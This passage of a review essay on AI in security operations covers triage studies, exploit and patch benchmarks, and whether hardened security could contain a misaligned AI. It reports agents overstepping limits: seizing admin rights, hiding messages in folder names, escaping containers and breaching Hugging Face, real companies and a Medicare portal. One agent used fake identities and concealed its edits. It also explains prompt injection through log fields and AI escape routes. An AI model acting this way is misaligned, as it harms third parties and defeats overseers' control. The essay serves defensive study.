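| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | An alert and the recording behind it | Nearly perfect at recognising false alarms (GPT-5) |
| Kassianik and colleagues | A question, searchable logs and usually the answers to earlier questions | 93.9% of points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Wu and colleagues | A question, a starting alert and 57 tables of logs | 0.606 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
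| Chona and colleagues | 75,000 to 135,000 log records | 3.8% of malicious events (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The table suggests that models investigate much better once someone tells them where to start. It cannot show how much that help contributed, because the models, attacks and scoring all differ.

The 3.8% result is less bad than it looks because Chona and colleagues counted every malicious event separately, while an analyst might need only one to discover an attack. They also used detection rules to decide which events were malicious, so a SIEM running the same rules should find those events without a language model. The result is a good reason to use conventional rules for the first search and give the model the alerts they raise.

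The 93.9% overstates the model's ability to investigate. Kassianik and colleagues used a public training exercise from 2017, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points from the questions alone, without any logs. Some of the answers were probably in its training data. GPT-5.6 Terra's scores are better evidence of real investigation, since it earned 18.4% without the logs and 92.1% with them. But a later run of the same model earned only 77.9%, and the researchers could not isolate the cause. The user account's verification status had changed between the runs, but other conditions may have changed too.

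More searching did not reliably raise scores. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls and scored 73.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 calls. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that agents often make extra searches after missing the important record.

Wu and colleagues built their test from eight attacks on a fictional company. They linked each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses it mentioned, then wrote questions that required following a chain of these links. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the finding one step before the end, 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on. Because of this partial credit, a model that scores 0.606 may have answered fewer than 60.6% of the questions correctly. Newer models have steadily improved on the test. GPT-4o scored 0.293 and o3 scored 0.456.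 Many of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the security products that produced the logs used in the test.

Meta and the security company CrowdStrike built a separate test that includes malware analysis, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025). They ran malicious programs on an isolated machine, recorded what the programs did, and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the records. Models answered 23% to 34% correctly. Guessing would score less than 1%, because a question can have several right options and a model gets credit only if it picks exactly those. On 588 questions about published reports of attacks, models scored 43% to 53% when they received the pages as images, and 5 to 10 points more when they received the text. Models that reason at length before answering gained surprisingly little. The test predates Claude 4 and GPT-5, so its scores are a poor guide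 to what models could do by 2026.

### Analysts with and without an assistant

Companies that sell an assistant ran or supported most of the larger controlled studies of analysts. The most informative is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as *phishing* (fraudulent messages, often meant to steal passwords). The study randomly divided 167 outside analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked unaided. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third received the emails in the same order without knowing that an agent had chosen it.

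Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as without it. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and nobody reads the emails it labels harmless. It falls to 3.1 when only 80% of the emails the agent labels malicious are malicious, the agent catches only 80% of the malicious emails, and the queue contains more of them. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had labeled harmless, and the other 17% came from its verdicts and explanations.

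Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them. Of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% and unaided analysts missed 17%. He concludes that analysts gain little by reading what the agent has dismissed. But the same figures support having analysts check a sample of the dismissed emails without seeing the verdict. This would take time, because the unaided analysts also flagged about 35% of the harmless emails.

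Other vendor-backed results are more modest. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used Dropzone AI's product finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study randomly assigned 148 people, and that Dropzone AI supported the project but did not influence its findings. In an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices, those using the company's Security Copilot were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. The 2026 survey of alert screening notes that nobody outside Microsoft has replicated this result.

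There is much less independent evidence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, studied 24 people who knew computer science but had never done intrusion detection. They missed fewer intrusions with a GPT-4 assistant. But each person judged only two samples alone and then two with help, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also accepted confident answers more readily, whether or not the answers were right.

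Summaries have a similar weakness. A study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), found that summaries a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. It also found that summaries analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read. Excessive reliance on the models was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 SOC workers. Bono's planted mistakes suggest that this concern is justified.

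### Where the false alarms go

Language models can greatly reduce the number of alerts that people have to read, but the base-rate problem recurs in the alerts the models escalate. AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in its test, or 1.2%. Attack alerts made up 18% of that test, far more than in a real SOC. If a SOC had 10,000 alerts a day and two were genuine, the same error rates would leave analysts with about 119 to read each day. More than 98% of those would be false, far above the 50% at which Axelsson expected people to lose trust.

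A SOC can cut the false alarms further, but only by missing more attacks. The most basic method in the same test raised about one false alarm, which would mean roughly ten a day for a SOC receiving 10,000 alerts daily. But it dismissed 40% of the attack alerts.

Language models ease the load on analysts, but they can miss attacks during triage. An overloaded analyst misses an attack because the alert stays unread. When a model misses one, the alert has a verdict and a plausible explanation attached, so the queue looks under control. Using a model is still an improvement if it makes fewer mistakes than people do, and unaided analysts in Bono's study missed about a fifth of the malicious emails.

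A security operations center (SOC) has to measure for itself how often its model closes genuine alerts, by rechecking some of the closed ones. Random checks take a long time to find a mistake when attacks are rare. If one closed alert in 10,000 is genuine, an analyst who rechecks 100 a day will find one about every 100 days. The SOC can get an answer sooner by staging harmless test attacks.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

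Attackers write some of the text that a SOC's model reads. Server logs, for example, can include the username entered in a login attempt and the browser description sent with a web request. An attacker controls both and can use them to write messages to the model, such as a claim that the activity is an authorised test. The model receives its instructions and the log as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's text instead of its instructions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Emails and program files give attackers more opportunity for it, since a sender can hide text in white letters and a malware author can write comments for the model analysing the code.

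*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports an experiment with instructions hidden in logs. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response, using 200 logs for each condition. Direct orders to override the model's instructions did not work. Text that tried to give the model a new role was most effective at changing its classifications. Summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications or recommendations, perhaps because a summary is free text and a classification has only a few possible values. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist these attacks better.

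The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. The instruction can mislead an analyst if the model only writes summaries, but if the model also closes alerts, an attacker may be able to hide an intrusion completely. Under the arrangement Bono recommends for email, if a hidden instruction caused the agent to classify a message as harmless, nobody would read that message.

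An attacker could use a defensive agent's containment powers against the organisation it protects. Planted records could make an administrator's account look hostile, so that the agent suspends it in the middle of an attack. A forged log entry could cause an agent that disconnects servers to take down a hospital's booking system. If an agent can read every log and also send messages outside the organisation, a hidden instruction could make it leak what it reads.

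*Poisoning the Watchtower* tests three kinds of protection. The software can mark clearly which part of the text is data, remove suspicious content from log fields, or restrict the model's answer to a fixed set of options. All three try to stop the model from being misled. Because they may fail, a SOC also needs limits that hold even when the model is wrong:

- The model that reads untrusted text has read-only access, like the six-alert triage agent.
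- A person approves any step that would interrupt work, and ordinary software refuses to disconnect certain machines whatever the model requests.
- Automatic steps are easy to reverse and expire after a short time.
- Conventional detection rules keep running, and the model cannot switch them off or delete their alerts.

Waiting for a person's approval gives an intruder more time. A sensible compromise is to let an agent take small steps on its own, such as blocking an unknown external IP address for ten minutes, but require approval for suspending an administrator's account.

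### Detecting attacks run by AI agents

That delay matters more when software runs the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 through suspicious activity on its own service. It investigated, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. A model's provider has an unusual advantage in detecting such campaigns because it can see one customer attacking many targets, while each target sees only the attacks on itself. The provider loses this advantage if attackers run a model on their own machines.

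Defenders then have to rely on their own logs. Anthropic reported that Claude made requests faster than any human team could and sometimes invented login details that did not work. This could show up as a burst of activity or a run of failed logins, but neither is a dependable sign, since an attacker can slow the agent down and better models will probably invent less. Rules that look for scanning or account misuse can still raise the alarm whether a person or an AI is responsible, but analysts may have much less time to act.

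## Measuring defensive capability apart from offensive capability

Attackers and defenders often use the same models, so a model's score at breaking into systems does not show which side it will help more. Both sides start by finding a flaw, but their work after that is different. Carlini's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw was complete once it took control of a test machine, whereas the patch had to keep genuine requests working and then be installed on every server.

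A successful attack is also easier to recognise than a successful defence. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) call a successful attack "self-certifying" in *CWE-bench*, because a crash or a stolen file proves that it worked. A patch that blocks one exploit may leave similar ones working, or may disable the feature that contained the flaw.

Attackers can also tolerate more failures. If an agent succeeds at one attempt in ten, an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one working exploit and can throw the rest away. A maintainer who receives 20 patches, two of them good, has to identify the good ones.

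### Exploiting and patching the same flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested agents on attack and repair with the same 40 flaws. These came from 25 real systems, and each had earned somebody a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which let users delete other organisations' projects because it never checked who owned them. Each flaw provided three tasks:

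- **Detect.** The agent gets the code without hints and writes an exploit. The exploit counts if it works on the current version and fails once a known flaw is repaired, which shows that it used that flaw. It also counts if it does obvious damage, such as taking down the server.
- **Exploit.** The agent gets a description of the flaw and has to achieve a stated effect, such as deleting a particular project.
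- **Patch.** The agent gets the description and has to change the code so that the researchers' exploit fails and the system's tests still pass. For Lunary, it was enough to add the user's organisation as a condition in the deletion command.

Agents had three attempts at each task. The best scores were 12.5% for detecting, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for patching, all with models from the first half of 2025.

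In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test of AI agents on *smart contracts*, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 flaws from 40 security audits. In an exploit task, the agent must drain a contract's funds on a test blockchain. In a patch task, the agent must make the exploit fail without breaking the contract.

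GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's page gives 71.0% for exploiting. OpenAI suggests that agents do best at exploiting flaws because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone. When they audited code, they sometimes stopped after finding one flaw.

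Success on EVMbench may not carry over to real attacks. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, found that at least four of the flaws the test labels "high severity" could not be exploited in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. Five agents tried to reproduce each attack without hints, and all 110 attempts failed, although the agent best at detection found 65% of the flaws. Zhou works for the blockchain security company BlockSec, which has a commercial interest in how well automated audits perform.

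*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 past attacks on smart contracts. The researchers could test patches in only 94 cases, partly because many smart contracts cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain. They tested each patch by replaying the original attack, which had to fail, and earlier legitimate transactions, which had to succeed. The second test matters because a contract that rejected every transaction would stop every attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 93 of the 94 attacks, but only one of those patches also let the legitimate transactions through.

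The table compares exploit and patch scores for the same agents.

| Test | Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | o3 in OpenAI's Codex | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| BountyBench | o3 in a simpler agent | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| EVMbench, from The Decoder | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 72% | 41.5% |
| CyberChainBench | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| CyberChainBench | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 42.3% | 21.3% |
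| CyberChainBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 20.2% | 1.1% |

On BountyBench, o3 looks much better at defence than at attack when it runs in Codex, but about equally good at both in a simpler agent that can only run terminal commands. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex's file-editing tools help more with patches than with exploits. The balance between attack and defence therefore depends on the software around a model as well as on the model itself.

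The two columns are not directly comparable in any of these tests. BountyBench uses the same flaws for both, but an exploit has to achieve one exact effect, while a patch only has to stop one known exploit and pass tests that may be incomplete. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, EVMbench's exploit and patch tasks cover smaller sets of flaws than its detection tasks, so the two percentages may describe different flaws. In CyberChainBench, the exploit score is the average share of the original attacker's profit that the agent took across 200 cases, while the patch score is the share of 94 cases in which the patch passed every check.

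How patches are checked can determine whether a model scores higher on defense or offense. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5's patches blocked 47.9% of the attacks, slightly above its exploit score of 43.7%. When patches also had to keep legitimate transactions working, its patch score fell to 23.4%.

### Finding a flaw before fixing it

*CyberGym* (2025) is a larger test of the step that attackers and defenders share. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best agents managed this about 20% of the time in 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to what newer models can do. The agent does not have to write a patch, so one that scores well could help either side.

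*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether an agent can repair flaws. It has 920 memory errors from 139 C and C++ projects. In the easier version, the agent gets an input that crashes the program and has to write a patch. In the harder version, it gets only the project and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it within 90 minutes and a budget of $10.

| What GPT-5.4 achieved | Share of tasks |
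|---|---|
| Patched the flaw when given the crashing input | 87.1% |
| Found a way to crash the program by itself | 67.9% |
| Also wrote a patch that stopped its own crash and passed the tests | 65.9% |
| Also stopped the crash from the original flaw | 22.2% |

Once GPT-5.4 had found a flaw, it wrote an acceptable patch 97% of the time (65.9/67.9). Finding flaws was therefore the harder part, although Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks let some superficial patches through. The last row matters more to a defender because the agent often fixed a different flaw from the one in the test. Those fixes are useful, but an attacker who knew about the original flaw could still use it.

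Older models' results show that a model's score for finding bugs can be a poor guide to how well it repairs them. On the first 615 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex found a crash in 30.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 24.9%. When given the crashing input, however, Opus patched 82.3% and GPT-5.2-Codex 58.5%. The budget partly explains this, because more than half of Opus's runs in the harder version hit the $10 limit.

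### Stricter tests of repair

Other researchers test whether a system can repair flaws without also asking it to exploit them. *Vul4Py* (2026) contains 100 flaws in Python projects, each with an exploit that the patch must stop and tests that the patched code must still pass. The agent OpenHands repaired 41 of the flaws. The agent's language model repaired at most four when researchers only asked it for a patch, and two inside a specialised repair tool.

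The 213 tasks in PatchBench are harder to pass by hiding a crash. Shen and colleagues chose C and C++ flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions that appear in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent could not copy the historical patch. To pass, a patch has to stop many variants of the crashing input and, on harmless inputs, give the same output as a hand-checked repair.

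GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks, stopped all the variants in 81.7%, and passed every check in 59.2%. Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, passed every check in 48.4%, even though it ran newer models than in the contest and had a larger budget than the other agents. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

CWE-bench, which the company Collinear AI published in November 2026, comes closer to an ordinary security audit. It has 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The researchers planted new flaws in real projects and told agents what each system does and which attackers it must withstand, but not what was wrong or how many places needed repair. An agent has an hour to find and fix the problem. It passes if the researchers' exploits fail and the original functions still work.

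| Agent | Passed, average attempt | Passed at least once in four | Passed all four times | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% | $0.04 |

These are the best results on an audit-and-repair test this broad, and the low cost of DeepSeek's model would let a small project run such audits often. But the columns are useful to different users. An attacker can make four attempts and keep whichever works, so success at least once is a fair measure of an exploit-writing agent. A defender benefits from repeated attempts only with a reliable way to identify the good patch, and real projects seldom have tests for flaws nobody has found yet. Consistency should matter more to someone who plans to install patches with little review, and GPT-6 Astra was slightly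 more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5.

CWE-bench also leaves out deliberately planted malicious code, so a good score would not show that an agent could have caught the xz backdoor.

### Agents that attack and defend at once

In all the tests so far, the agent works undisturbed. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), agents attacked and defended at the same time, as the systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge did. In each of 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box, each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to break into their opponent's machine and protect their own.

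| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks nearly twice as successful as attack if one patch counts as success, and less successful if the services also have to keep running. Defending agents often caused outages by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins. Only three of the 11 matches with a winner were decided by an attacker capturing one of the secret files that earn points.

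Balassone and colleagues conclude from the lack of statistically significant differences that attack and defence were about equally hard under the stricter conditions. Their sample is too small to support that conclusion. With the services running, the 95% confidence interval for attack minus defence is −13.6 to +22.3 percentage points, so either side could have had a large advantage.

Defenders also had full administrator access to their machine, while attackers began with only a network address. Even in the strictest row, defenders get credit when the attacker failed to find anything. The researchers had to redirect some agents. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software.

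*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes similar 20-minute matches between different models on ten machines and reports wins, ties and losses. A model could win by attacking well or by defending well, so its wins do not measure either ability separately.

### One server, five flaws

A defender's success depends on the goal. Suppose a company's server has five flaws. A defending agent can stop the known exploit for 80% of flaws, and an attacking agent can exploit half of any flaws left open. On a benchmark that scores one flaw at a time, the defender scores 80% and the attacker 50%.

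But the company needs to close all five flaws. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, the chance of closing them all is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Each flaw has a 20% chance of staying open and, if it does, a 50% chance of being exploitable, so the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Now suppose that one in ten of the working patches breaks the service, and the company has to withdraw it. That leaves 72% of flaws closed. If a quarter of the remaining patches also arrive after the attacker is ready, only 54% of flaws are closed in time.

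| What a patch has to do | Flaws closed | All five closed | Attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the exploit | 80% | 33% | 41% |
| Also keep the service running | 72% | 19% | 53% |
| Also be installed in time | 54% | 5% | 73% |

The agents are equally capable in every row, but the likely winner changes. Real flaws are not independent. An agent that understands one of several similar mistakes will probably fix the others, so closing all five is more likely than the table shows. But the table's figures apply only if somebody already knows about all five.

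Deadlines also have a large effect in practice. In the harder version of CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2-Codex found and repaired a flaw in 8.3% of tasks within 30 minutes, 15.3% within an hour and 20.7% within 90 minutes.

### What developers and institutes report

Developers and government institutes mostly test new models for offensive capability. Zhang, Ji and colleagues note that the British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, to test models before release. Anthropic also used it in its safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

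The UK AI Security Institute also uses attack ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step intrusion. How far the model gets helps show what an attacker could attempt. But if nobody is defending the network, the result does not show whether an alert security team would have noticed and stopped the attack.

Offensive scores have risen quickly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites the UK institute's finding that, across more than 30 advanced systems, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years. The review also describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 cases in which agents must turn a crashing input into a working exploit. The review warns that such tests share no common scale and do not estimate how likely real attacks are.

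Measuring offensive capability makes sense for an institute that has to decide whether a model is dangerous, but the results are much less useful for deciding whether the benefits of releasing the model to defenders would outweigh that danger. Developers publish some evidence of defensive work, such as Anthropic's count of patched flaws and Google's count of fixes by CodeMender. These counts depend on how much code a company scans and how quickly maintainers respond, so they cannot show whether one model is a better defender than another.

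A developer could compare offensive and defensive capability more fairly by testing each new model on exploiting and repairing the same unpublished flaws, with equal time and money for both. The developer could also report how often the model's first patch was correct, since a maintainer may have no good way to choose among several patches.

### Measuring the benefit in real organisations

Even a perfect repair score would not show that organisations suffer fewer break-ins. BountyBench converts its results into money by adding up the bounties for the flaws that agents patched, which come to $69,508. That total combines eight agents working on the same 40 flaws, so it counts many bounties several times. No single agent patched flaws with bounties totalling more than $14,422. Bounties are also what companies paid for reports of flaws, which may be very different from the damage an attack would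 have caused.

Measuring the benefit of a defensive tool would require a comparison group. Organisations that adopt new tools early probably have better security staff already, so they might suffer fewer breaches even without the tools. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing at random which organisations get a tool first and comparing them with those still waiting.

Measuring a defensive tool's effect by counting breaches would take a very large trial. If 5% of organisations suffer a serious breach each year and the tool halves that, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Breach counts can also mislead, because a tool that improves detection will reveal intrusions that would otherwise be missed, and so could appear to increase the number of attacks.

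Time to repair is easier to measure. Suppose half of organisations normally install an important patch within 43 days, the median in Verizon's 2026 report, and a tool raises that share to 70%. About 90 organisations with the tool and 90 without it would be enough to detect the change. Researchers would have to count the days from when somebody reported the flaw until the last affected machine was running the patch, and also record outages and patches that administrators had to withdraw. They could then hire the same team to stage attacks on both groups and see whether faster repair made break-ins harder.

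As an intermediate step, Balassone and colleagues propose adding realistic obstacles to contests between agents, such as patches that go out in stages or conflict with other software. They also suggest measuring how long each side takes. This would show which obstacles delay defenders the most, though not how often real organisations face them.

Existing studies provide parts of such a measure. Bono's trial for Microsoft randomly assigned analysts to work with or without an AI agent, but it counted correctly sorted emails rather than avoided breaches. Anthropic's dashboard tracks real software flaws from report to patch, but it has no comparison group and does not record whether anyone installs the patch or how many breaches are avoided.

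Programmes that give selected defenders early access to new models could fill some of this gap. Anthropic chose the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, so comparing them with outsiders would be unreliable. If a future programme had more suitable applicants than places, its organisers could choose the first group at random and publish repair times for applicants with and without access. Fifty organisations would be enough to detect only a very large difference, so several developers would probably have to pool their results.

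## Whether hardened computer security would constrain a misaligned AI

Faster repairs make a company safer from thieves and spies. They may do less against a misaligned AI, which can start out inside the company with a password that its developers gave it. The safety agendas of 2021 and 2022 nevertheless hoped that better security would restrain such a system. The argument runs like this:

1. Much of the harm a misaligned AI could do requires computers it has no permission to use. It might copy its weights to a machine its developers cannot switch off, take over computing power, or get into a power company's systems.
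2. To use those computers, it needs a route, such as a software flaw, a careless setting, a stolen password or a helpful person.
3. Better security closes some routes and makes others slower or easier to notice.

Therefore, better security limits the harm.

Hendrycks and his co-author argue in the forum post that a strategic AI would have reason to gather power whatever its goal, because power makes most goals easier to reach. The argument about security doesn't depend on the AI being this ambitious, since in several incidents in 2026, agents broke into other organisations' computers just to finish a test.

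### Routes and barriers

Closing routes one at a time helps less than it seems to. Suppose an AI has 20 possible routes to a computer, each with an independent 10% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Permanently closing ten of them lowers this only to 65%.

Putting several barriers in a row on each route works much better. If each of the 20 routes has three independent barriers, and the AI has a 10% chance of passing each barrier, its chance of getting through a given route is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Its chance of getting through at least one route falls to about 2%. But if all three barriers rely on the same login service, one flaw in that service can open all three.

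An AI can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that makes someone stop the AI, the chance that it gets through before being stopped is about 2% (0.001/0.051). So a barrier that the AI would eventually get past can still be worth having, provided that somebody acts on the alarm.

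### From sealed boxes to model weights

Computer scientists were thinking about how to confine programs long before they needed to confine AI systems. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson pointed out that a program could leak data through channels not meant for communication, for example by varying how heavily it loaded the machine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents similarly passed each other messages in folder names.

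Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the people guarding a confined AI would be the weak point in its confinement. In 2002 he played the AI in text conversations with two volunteers who had said they would keep it locked up, and both let him out. He kept the conversations secret and won only one of three later games played for money, so the evidence is anecdotal. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI that could only answer questions would probably be safer than an unrestricted one, but still dangerous.

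More recent work concentrates on protecting model weights, mostly from human thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion among about fifty experts in July 2025. Participants said many leading AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, and might not notice a break-in for a long time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the event.

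Some protections against the theft of a model's weights would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, they could be copied out in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but it would take about 116 days if a device outside the AI's reach limited unapproved traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. The limit works even if the AI finds a flaw in the machine it runs on, because a different machine enforces it. It fails if the AI can change the limit or persuade someone to lift it.

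### Unknown flaws at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are a first empirical test of the argument. The agents involved were trying to complete tasks people had given them, and many ran without the safeguards included in the versions customers use.

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment began leaving notes for each other on an internal service that supplied their software packages, using a shared password OpenAI had given them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found a previously unknown flaw in late June and made themselves administrators of the service. Staff discovered this on 5 July. They withdrew the shared password from new work, blocked the faulty functions and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Agents had reached the internet again about 47 hours later.

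The agents were looking for answers to an exploit-writing test, and some inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. One agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to download four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to two flaws in how the site processed datasets, both of which the company says it has fixed.

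If Hugging Face had repaired those flaws earlier, the agents probably could not have entered its production systems by that route, but they could still have used the exposed credentials to get into the users' accounts. At OpenAI, repairing the first flaw delayed the agents by less than two days. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a later release of the package software lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Fixing seven of them beforehand might still have left the agents a way out.

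Several of the important flaws were mistakes about what to trust, which a memory-safe language would not have prevented. In one, the service accepted a forged credential and returned a valid one. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from that environment.

One step depended on a flaw that was already public. On 19 July, agents adapted a published Linux exploit to escape from a container (a sealed-off area for running a program) and moved through OpenAI's connected systems. If a patch existed by then, installing it promptly would have stopped that step.

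Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced the alert to the test and said there was no need to stop the run, but two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore relies heavily on OpenAI itself.

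CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company also concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), no model had ever produced a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. When OpenAI later gave agents the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100, a much bigger effect than the July repairs had. But this depends on the model following its instructions, which a more seriously misaligned AI might not do.

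### Open networks and weak passwords

The OpenAI case led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the test environment.

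In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target. It used basic methods to get in and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner installed the package and leaked credentials that Claude then used. In the sixth run, Claude scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a web application through an exposed page and a well-known type of flaw.

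Claude left the test environment through an open connection and didn't need a software flaw, so better software there would have made no difference. Someone could have found the connection by checking whether the test machine could reach an outside website. Stronger passwords and fewer exposed pages on the victims' systems would have blocked much of what Claude did. The scanner should have run unknown packages in isolation, without access to useful credentials.

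Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. That is fair for much of the activity, but in all four runs against the first company, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. A newer model stopped when it reached that conclusion, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

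### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, a precaution that the security company's scanner lacked.

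AISI reported that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went beyond the test's limits, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one left. The rates also come from a hard task under unusually permissive conditions, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

AISI found no harm but judged that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day, and that some of the attempts the two organisations described succeeded.

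### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is closest to the concern behind the 2022 agendas. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking for public data on skin medicine spending in Victoria, Australia. When Medicare's statistics service refused a request, the agent found a vulnerability and used it to reach internal files, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. OpenAI said the agent did not access individual patients' records.

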